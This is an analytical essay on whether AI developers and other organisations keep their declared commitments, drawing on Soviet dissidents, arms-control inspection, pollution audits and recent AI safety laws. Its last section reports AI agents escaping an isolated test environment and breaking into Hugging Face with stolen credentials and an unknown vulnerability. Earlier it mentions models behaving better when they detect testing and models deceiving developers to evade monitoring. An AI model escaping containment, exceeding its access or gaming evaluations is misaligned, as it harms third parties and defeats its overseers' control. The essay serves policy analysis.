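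### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to acknowledge this publicly. The revision also removed persuasion from the main dangers the framework tracked. Fortune (2025) quoted Adler's complaint that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was glad overall that the company had updated the document.

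A promise can depend on what other people do and still be definite. "I'll bring the van if you bring the boxes" is clear, and it gives the other person a reason to bring the boxes. Conditional pledges could work similarly between AI companies, since each might be willing to slow down if it knew the others would. But such pledges work badly if nobody can tell whether the condition holds.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has developed or is about to develop an extremely capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The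 chance that all five have them is only about 33%, and a single exception would release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic would also need to know how strong the others' safeguards were, and it concedes that it will often lack that information.

Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, a close race that includes at least one careless developer. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would do the least good in such a race. It may be right, but the danger is also greatest then, and if every company reasons this way, none will pause. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since by its own logic only rules for everyone would solve the problem.

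OpenAI halted important training for two weeks in the summer without waiting for its competitors, and stopped again in September. This suggests that a company of its size can withstand the losses from a short pause on its own, though it might not withstand those from an open-ended one.

Anthropic's third conditional promise is to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and costs no more to adopt. OpenAI's August measures might have been an early test of this promise. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its existing guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. The leading companies did sign a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but pacing, unlike a pause, doesn't require anyone to stop.

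## Were Soviet officials ever held to the letter of their own words?

Watchdogs now ask AI companies whether they have kept their own rules. A few Soviet citizens asked the same of their state in the 1960s, at much greater risk. Foreign governments later did so too, over human rights and missiles, and the method worked best with missiles.

### A logician reads the constitution

Alexander Volpin was a mathematical logician who distrusted ordinary language because its words have too many meanings. The Soviet authorities arrested him over some irreverent poems, confined him to a psychiatric hospital and exiled him to Kazakhstan, and he used the time to read the Soviet constitution and the Code of Criminal Procedure. Benjamin Nathans, a historian of the dissidents, told Schneider in *The Long Shadow of Soviet Dissent* that Volpin found in them something close to the unambiguous language he wanted.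 The laws set out what people may do, must do and must not do. Volpin thought they were fairly good and that life would be much better if the state obeyed them.

Most official language was too vague to be much use to a critic. Nobody could show that a factory had failed at "the further strengthening of responsibility". But Article 111 of the 1936 constitution required courts to hear cases in public unless the law made an exception, so anyone a guard turned away at the door could tell something was wrong. Volpin didn't object to people ignoring the slogans. Platt and Nathans mention that he pointed out in 1964 that no law obliged Soviet citizens to believe in communism. They think Yurchak's picture of dissidents as people obsessed with the literal truth of ideology is close to caricature.

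Earlier underground groups had appealed to Lenin instead. Literary Hub's *From Leninism to Legalism*, an extract from Nathans's book, explains that the law served better because it was short and already binding, while the Marxist-Leninist classics filled dozens of volumes and seldom specified what a state institution should do. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, later a prominent dissident, set out to read Lenin from cover to cover to learn where the country had gone wrong, and had lost all respect for him by the time she reached 1917. Petr Grigorenko, a former major general, thought the constitution was bad too. "It doesn't suit us at all," he wrote. "But it suits the authorities even less."

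Others had tried this before. Edele (2025), in *Moscow’s rights-defenders*, notes that religious believers cited the constitution as soon as it appeared in 1936, and that some people in Kazakhstan opened new mosques on that basis. The Moscow group was the first to do this systematically and on behalf of other people.

### An open trial, with passes

In September 1965 the KGB arrested Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had published satirical fiction abroad under pseudonyms. Volpin asked for an open trial conducted according to the code, not for their release. According to *The Dictatorship of Reason* (Nathans, 2007), he chose not to read their stories, presumably because his demand would have been the same whatever they had written.

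Volpin called a "glasnost meeting" on Pushkin Square for 5 December, Constitution Day. The written appeal asked people to shout only the planned slogans and to leave as soon as the authorities told them to. Most of his friends thought he was naive, because everybody had grown up thinking Soviet law was just for show. Volpin answered that people who thought so were part of the problem.

About fifty people took part and around two hundred watched. Within twenty minutes, KGB men had confiscated the posters, one of which read "Respect the Soviet Constitution", and detained the people holding them. Time's *Orderly Public Procedures* reported that plainclothesmen questioned Volpin for two and a half hours. When they asked why he had carried that poster, he replied, "Is it wrong to demand respect for the constitution?" They lectured him and let him go, but universities expelled about forty students,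 and Vladimir Bukovsky, whom the authorities had seized three days before the meeting, spent eight months in a psychiatric ward.

The government then announced that the trial would be open, possibly because Western newspapers and radio stations had reported the demonstration. When the trial began in February 1966, guards admitted only people with special passes. Officials had formally met the demand but decided for themselves what "open" meant, much as a Komsomol committee decided what counted as youth work.

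Sinyavsky's and Daniel's wives were entitled to attend the trial, and they wrote down what people said. Dissidents typed up the transcript and placed each day's proceedings beside that day's Soviet press reports so that readers could compare them. Nathans later found the government's unreleased transcript and judged the wives' version about 95% accurate. The court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labour camp and Daniel to five.

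Later in 1966 the authorities added articles to the criminal code that made it easier to prosecute "slander" of the Soviet system and disorderly gatherings. In January 1967 Bukovsky and his friends went back to Pushkin Square to protest against another round of arrests. According to a court document on the site Soviet History Lessons, one of their banners demanded the revision of an "anti-constitutional Decree". The literalists were now accusing the state of passing laws that broke its own constitution. Bukovsky was sentenced to three years for the protest.

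### The Chronicle and its corrections

From April 1968, Moscow dissidents produced a typed news bulletin, *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which readers retyped with carbon paper and passed on. It reported arrests, searches and trials drily and noted which procedures the authorities had broken. *Galanskov-Ginzburg trial, Protests 1967-1968* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2013), an online translation from the first issue, summarises a letter by eighty people about the trial of Alexander Ginzburg, who had compiled the documents on the Sinyavsky case. They asked for a new hearing before different judges, "in full conformity with the rules of legal procedure", and for the punishment of officials who had broken the law.

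The editors also told readers about mistakes in earlier issues, according to a preface put online by Amnesty International (2021). This was prudent, since the usual charge against such people was slander. It also meant that the *Chronicle* met a standard that hardly any official newspaper did.

All this failed to make the state more law-abiding, as the dissidents had wanted, and at least for a time it helped to make the state less so. Nathans told Popp, in *And Yet, They Persisted*, that none of the dissidents' open letters to the government received a written answer, and that the courts always convicted. The trials were much more respectable than Stalin's, with real evidence and no torture, but they made the defendants look like martyrs. The KGB reacted by relying less on courts and more on punishments outside the law, such as dismissal from work, forced emigration or confinement in a psychiatric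 hospital.

More support might not have helped. Edele estimates that perhaps a thousand people signed the Moscow dissidents' letters. The Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported in 1944, collected about 120,000 signatures for a single appeal in 1966, but they did not get the right to go home until 1989.

### Havel's case for taking the law at its word

In the later part of *The Power of the Powerless*, Havel answers the objection that quoting laws to a state that treats them as a façade will not influence it. He argues that the state needs the façade. Laws let a judge or prosecutor believe that he is upholding justice when he convicts somebody for circulating a manuscript. They also give thousands of officials a common set of forms, without which they could hardly co-ordinate their work. Since the state cannot stop pretending to obey the law, it has to respond somehow when a citizen asks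 it to obey.

Havel said he had often seen policemen and judges suddenly become anxious to follow procedure correctly when they faced an experienced dissident or a brave lawyer and their own names might be made public. He did not think correct procedure made a society good, and he warned against treating the law as an end in itself.

The trials of the 1960s partly support Havel's argument, since officials did become more careful. But the argument holds only while the state needs the ritual, and the KGB found that it could often avoid a trial by having a psychiatrist commit the dissident, which involved much less exposure.

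### Thirty-five governments and a physicist

Meanwhile, the dissidents had begun writing to a different audience. In January 1968 Larisa Bogoraz, Daniel's wife, and Pavel Litvinov addressed an appeal to the public at home and abroad, listing the violations at Ginzburg's trial. An article in Eurozine (2008) argues that the choice of audience astonished people more than the appeal's contents. Soviet leaders did care what foreigners thought. Nathans found a Politburo transcript in which Leonid Brezhnev complained at length about Western coverage and cited an article in *The Baltimore Sun*.

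On 1 August 1975 Brezhnev and the leaders of thirty-four other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which gave his critics a new text to cite. Soviet diplomats had wanted the Act for years because it confirmed Europe's postwar borders. In exchange they had accepted passages on human rights, the reunion of families and the flow of information. The Act was not a legally binding treaty. *The Helsinki Effect* (LeBlanc, 2002) notes that the Act's principles included both non-intervention in other states' internal affairs and respect for human rights, and that most people expected non-intervention to prevail if the two conflicted.

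Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to monitor compliance with it, and within a year people had formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. They collected complaints from prisoners, believers and people refused permission to emigrate, matched them to the Act's provisions, and tried to get their reports to the other signatories. The signatories had agreed to hold follow-up conferences, where unanswered complaints could be raised again in front of Soviet diplomats.

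The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977, eight months before the first conference opened in Belgrade, and a court later gave him seven years in a camp and five in exile. Another member, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years. At Belgrade, American delegates raised individual cases and Soviet delegates called this interference. The closing document needed everyone's consent and contained no commitment on human rights. More Western governments spoke up at the next conference, held in Madrid from 1980 to 1983. During that conference, the last three members of the Moscow group who were still free dissolved the group.

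Until then, Soviet citizens who quoted the Act had mostly gone to prison for it. This changed after Gorbachev came to power. At a third conference, in Vienna, his diplomats offered Western governments a meeting on human rights, to be hosted in Moscow. They first wanted the Soviet Union to release prisoners, allow more emigration and stop jamming foreign radio. The Soviet Union had gone a long way towards meeting these demands by January 1989, when Western governments accepted the offer. The meeting took place in the autumn of 1991, about three months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Its participants declared that human-rights commitments were not exclusively a state's internal affair, which settled the conflict LeBlanc describes, at least on paper.

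### Did Helsinki bring down communism?

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the human-rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule. He says they changed what East and West negotiated about and gave scattered opposition groups a common platform. Charter 77, the Czechoslovak movement Havel helped found, cited the Act in its first declaration, and Havel was president twelve years later.

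The timing is a problem for this view. Arrests had largely silenced the Soviet monitors by 1982, and the East European governments fell only after Gorbachev had made clear that he would not send troops to save them. Nathans, who admires the dissidents, thinks they drained the Soviet system of legitimacy by showing repeatedly that it could not keep its own laws. Yet he thinks the dismal economy of the late 1970s and early 1980s was probably more important.

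An essay by the historian James Mark and colleagues argues that socialist states had helped shape the international human-rights system, partly for strategic reasons and partly from conviction, so the norms of 1975 were not simply a Western import. This may help explain why Soviet leaders signed the passages on rights and then found them hard to dismiss.

The Act probably explains more about who was ready to lead in 1989, and what language they used, than about why the governments gave way. The concessions during the Vienna conference are the best evidence that the text influenced Soviet conduct, but nobody can say how much Gorbachev would have conceded without it.

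### Counting missiles

On 8 December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their numbers, dimensions and locations. These lists were almost entirely literal, and if a Soviet official wrote that a base held a certain number of SS-20s, an American could go there and count them.

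From July 1988, inspection teams visited the declared sites to compare the lists with what was there. Other teams watched as crews burned, exploded or crushed the missiles, fired some of them off without warheads, and cut up the launchers. Inspectors then returned to check that the bases had closed.

Each side could also demand short-notice inspections, up to twenty a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. The visiting team gave at least sixteen hours' notice of its arrival in the country, but named the site only after it had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and one hour to stop moving missiles out of the site.

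One factory, at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, needed permanent monitoring because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Up to thirty Americans lived beside the plant and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Utah. Both arrangements lasted until 2001.

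| Destroyed by 1 June 1991 | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Soviet SS-20 | 654 |
| Other Soviet missiles | 1,192 |
| American Pershing | 403 |
| American cruise missiles | 443 |
| Total | 2,692 |

The promise was narrower than it sounded, because each country could remove and keep a missile's nuclear device and guidance system before destroying the missile. Reading the treaty literally also led to disputes. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned and the Soviets had not listed. The Soviet government replied that it had transferred them before signing and no longer owned them. The United States accused it of bad faith, and neither government suggested that the list had been a formality.

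Soviet statements about weapons could be false. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where an earlier treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty. The claim about space tracking was an ordinary lie, and it was eventually admitted because people on both sides still cared what the radar was for.

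So in the same years, the Soviet state produced editorials that nobody read for their meaning and tables of missiles that foreigners checked with tape measures. Soviet officials could still make literal statements, but whether they did depended on who would read the text and what that reader could do about it.

### What made officials answer

| | Soviet law | Helsinki Final Act | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
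| Text | Constitution and codes, which the state could amend | Joint text, which no state could amend alone | Joint text with lists of missiles |
| Outside forum | Foreign press and radio | Follow-up conferences | A joint commission of the two governments |
| Access to facts | Relatives' notes, letters from prisoners | Local monitors, until their arrest | Foreign inspectors on the spot |
| Cost of refusal | Embarrassment | Embarrassment, later diplomatic concessions withheld | The other side could keep or rebuild its missiles |
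| Result | More careful trials, then more punishment without trial | Arrests, then partial compliance after 1986 | Both sides destroyed the listed missiles |

Soviet officials came closest to doing what they had said when four conditions held: they could not rewrite the text alone, someone outside their control could raise a breach, that person could see the facts, and refusing to comply meant losing something they wanted. The Helsinki monitors had the text and, from 1977, a forum for raising breaches, but they lost access to the facts whenever the KGB arrested them. The American inspectors at Votkinsk, by contrast, had a treaty right to be there.

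Three cases cannot prove that these conditions produce compliance, and the missile case differs from the others because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. Earlier Soviet leaders had rejected most on-site inspection as spying, and they would have faced much the same consequences. By 1987 Gorbachev was willing to accept so much inspection that the Americans, who had asked to inspect almost anywhere, reduced their demand to keep Soviet inspectors out of their own defence plants. Inspection may have helped the Americans believe his promise more than it made him keep it.

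He could also keep it without changing the Soviet system, since a state can burn 654 SS-20s and remain a one-party state. It could not have remained one for long while honouring the constitution's guarantees of free speech and assembly. Taking official words literally at home therefore exposed a gap that the leadership could not close. Volpin's followers exposed it to a small audience, and perestroika later exposed it to everyone, whether Gorbachev reopened the question, as Yurchak thinks, or officials finally won an old argument, as Humphrey thinks. Nathans told Popp that Gorbachev's *glasnost* came straight from the dissidents' vocabulary, but party drafters had used the word before Volpin's meeting.

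Rulers can also close the gap between law and practice by changing the law. Edele argues that Vladimir Putin's government learned from the KGB's embarrassments and changed the constitution and laws to permit the repression it wanted. Yurchak's remarks on Russian political trials suggest that law and practice still matched poorly in 2014. Where they now match better, Volpin's method of demanding that officials obey the law is less useful, because police who obey it may still arrest the protester.

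## Does outside checking make organisations do what they declare?

The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a government that wanted to find any missile the Soviets had hidden, whereas a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. In a stricter sense, external verification means that someone outside the company checks a commitment against evidence the company has not selected. Many audits don't meet this standard, and some may be as ritualistic as the promises they are supposed to check.

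### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). He argued that people were demanding more from audits than audits could deliver. Auditors can seldom observe the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it and whether that system leaves records. The organisation then rearranges its work to produce better records.

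Suppose a hospital promises to learn from surgical errors. The auditor confirms that an error committee exists, that it met four times last year and that somebody signed the minutes. The hospital passes, although the auditor has not found out whether surgeons report their errors or whether patients are safer. If audits of AI companies worked like this, readers would take neither the company's pledge nor the auditor's certificate literally.

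In an article for The Independent, Power wrote that audits, "often very demanding" ones, were needed because fraud and waste tend to spread without strict outside oversight. But he objected that Britain had relied too much on a narrow kind of audit and let it displace more local, face-to-face ways of holding people to account. The evidence for his larger theory was incomplete. In *The audit society*, an essay of second thoughts about his book, Power (2000) conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the boom in auditing was not just British.

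### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence has since come from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that had existed there since 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a report every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three different seasons, measured what came out of the pipes and chimneys, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules otherwise looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

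Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator mostly reviewed the reports as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, and lost. Yet a plant that failed to submit a report risked losing its water and electricity. Submitting a report mattered, but hardly anyone relied on its contents, so the audits had become something close to ritual speech.

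Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a randomly selected half, approximately, of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

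The other plants went on choosing their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
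| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |

Auditors chosen by the plants reported unusually many readings just under the limit, low enough to look legal but not so low as to look suspicious. The new arrangement, which assigned auditors to plants, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

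The plants with assigned auditors also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants', about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine. They estimated very tentatively that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

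However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants responded more to the limit the regulator enforced than to the legal one. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the legal limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

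The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes probably depended on one another. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and even with rechecks, an auditor who needed the plant's business next year would have a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the rechecking teams began to collude with the auditors.

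The control plants support Power's account of auditing as ritual, but the experiment also shows that a ritual audit can become informative within two years. Everybody already knew that the old reports were unreliable, but nothing had changed as a result. Auditors became more truthful when they no longer lost business for reporting accurately.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry first tried a shared pledge with no outside check. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

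The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

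King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference using the emissions reports that US law requires from individual plants. They had data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. When the programme began, the companies in it were dirtier than average for their branch, and they then improved no faster than companies outside it. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies.

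The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A typical member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress without showing whether the programme worked. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Later studies estimated that, before outside certification, membership raised plants' pollution intensity by 15% but made accidents less likely.

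King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need "informed outsiders" who could investigate companies and impose sanctions. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute had twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so its example may not be easy to copy.

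The chemical industry did introduce outside checks. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every company in Responsible Care needed outside certification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

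Third-party certification does not seem to have done much to reduce emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

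Power's argument is a plausible explanation. The certifiers assessed management systems, and a company with an excellent system for setting emissions targets can still set easy ones. American plants also already had to report their emissions to the government, so regulators may have learned little from a certificate. In Gujarat, the rechecks measured the pollution itself, and the new audits gave the regulator its first fairly reliable figures from auditors.

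### Inspectors, customers and bad records

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see when they kept promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

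Those two findings can be reconciled. A manager who expects a fine next week may promise anything to get rid of the inspector, while one who volunteers a promise is more likely to mean it. Regular inspections then make it harder to neglect that promise when the plant is busy. But regulators don't choose at random which plants to watch, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment.

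Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore worked worst at the plants that most needed to change. Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace enforcement backed by penalties.

Customers can do some of the checking. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified to management standards set by ISO, the international standards body. The firms chose how fully to comply according to what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Two firms with the same certificate could behave quite differently, and a buyer who looked only at the certificate would not see the difference.

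### What does a pass tell an outsider?

In the earlier example, half of the 200 firms are careful and half are careless. If they all sign the pledge, an outsider still has only even odds that any given signatory is careful. An auditor then examines every firm. The figures in the table are again invented.

| | Demanding audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
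| Careless firms that pass | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Chance that a firm that passes is careful | 82% | 53% |
| Chance that a firm that fails is careful | 11% | 33% |

Of the 110 firms that pass the demanding audit, 90 are careful. The lenient audit takes up everyone's time, and the outsider learns almost nothing from it about the firms that passed.

A second audit is useful if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. A firm that passes two demanding audits of this kind has a 95% chance of being careful, while passing two lenient ones raises the chance only to 56%. If both auditors rely on the same company documents, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the second pass will add very little evidence that the firm is careful.

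The Gujarat figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Where plants chose their own auditors, 56% of readings were within the limit, but auditors reported 85% as within it. Even if these auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, only about 66% of their reported passes were correct. Under the new arrangement, up to 92% could have been correct.

Passing an uninformative check can also do harm. King and Lenox described membership of an industry programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful and gives them something to show after an accident. A certificate would do this even better than a company's own signature, because it appears to come from someone independent.

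### What would work for AI companies?

These cases suggest that outside checking is most likely to change what an organisation does when the organisation neither chooses nor pays the checker, and when someone repeats part of the checker's work. Access to the facts and consequences for failure also matter, as they did with the Soviet promises. Only the Gujarat experiment combined all of these conditions, so the evidence for using them together comes largely from one study of mostly textile plants.

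The change in who pays auditors would be fairly easy to copy. AI developers could pay into a common fund, which a public body could use to hire and assign auditors. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An auditor might need months to understand how one AI developer trains and tests its models, and few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors stay with a client for more than a year when its business takes a long time to learn.

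Consequences can also carry over to AI audits, but only if someone is already able and willing to impose them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Plants had reason to worry about a more truthful report because it went to a regulator that sometimes acted. An honest AI auditor may change nothing if it reports only to the company's own board or to a government with no power to respond.

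Access is more difficult with AI. Anyone with the right equipment can take a sample from a chimney, but an AI developer may run its most capable models only on its own computers. The auditor then depends on the developer to provide the right version, with the same safeguards as the one staff or customers will use. One advantage of unannounced rechecks in Gujarat was that plants couldn't run their pollution controls just for the visit, as they could when they knew the auditor was coming. Surprise tests wouldn't fully solve the problem for AI, because a model might behave better whenever it could detect that it was being tested, whether or not the developer knew about the test.

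The Gujarat method is hardest to apply to AI where it relied on repeated measurements. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditor and the college measured the same pollutants at the same outlet by the same procedure, so a consistent gap between their readings pointed to a bad auditor, and the researchers could base the auditor's pay on that gap. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Two competent teams could test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon and disagree because one spent longer finding effective prompts. Paying them for agreeing might just encourage them to use the same easy test.

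Some parts of a safety framework can be checked in much the same way as a chimney's emissions. An auditor with access to the company's logs could establish whether a required test took place before release, whether the tested model was the one that customers received, and how many employees could copy its weights. A second auditor checking the same logs should get the same answers. Such an audit would catch a company that skipped its tests, but not one that ran every required test when the tests were poor. Auditors may also concentrate on dates and signatures because they can settle those.

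Researchers would also struggle to tell whether such audits made AI safer. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because they had ten years of emissions reports from companies inside and outside the programme. They noted that the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the United States, and that in many other industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

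## Who checks AI safety commitments now, and what follows from a false one?

In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. AI developers still mostly choose their own outside checkers, if they have any. Some developers also face laws against false statements about safety, and in November 2026 California took one developer to court. These arrangements differ in who chooses the checker, what the checker may see, and what happens to a company that breaks a commitment.

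### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also bars it from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about whether it is following the framework, or about catastrophic risks from its models. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

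A company that broke its own safety framework used to risk only its reputation. Now California's attorney general can also ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the framework, and if it promises only that it "may pause", the attorney general can't enforce a pause.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators, and it picks them itself. A broader bill, SB 1047, would have required independent audits every year, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 from the start and that lawmakers diluted it after lobbying by the technology industry.

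The state sees a company's published framework, which may omit trade secrets and security details, and summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Employees could tell the state much more. But Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the law's protection mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

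SB 53 is based on the idea of "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and they consider it unsettled how much detail a framework must contain. The people who could verify these claims are also in demand elsewhere. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

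New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois has passed a law of the same general kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which is binding. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it because following it is the easiest way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

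| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state oversight office | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
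| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that SB 53 fully covers. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe the European Union €600 million.

The Commission also has the best access. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require the company to give them access, including to the source code if necessary. It can fine a company for giving misleading answers. Companies that sign the code promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, or the model is about as safe as one already tested. On paper, this is the nearest thing in AI to the American inspectors at Votkinsk,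 although the company usually chooses the evaluators. The power to impose fines is only four months old, so it is too early to say how willing the Commission is to use it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that the agents had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated. They had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

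The state concluded that the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore hack another company for days without its developer having to report it to the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill.

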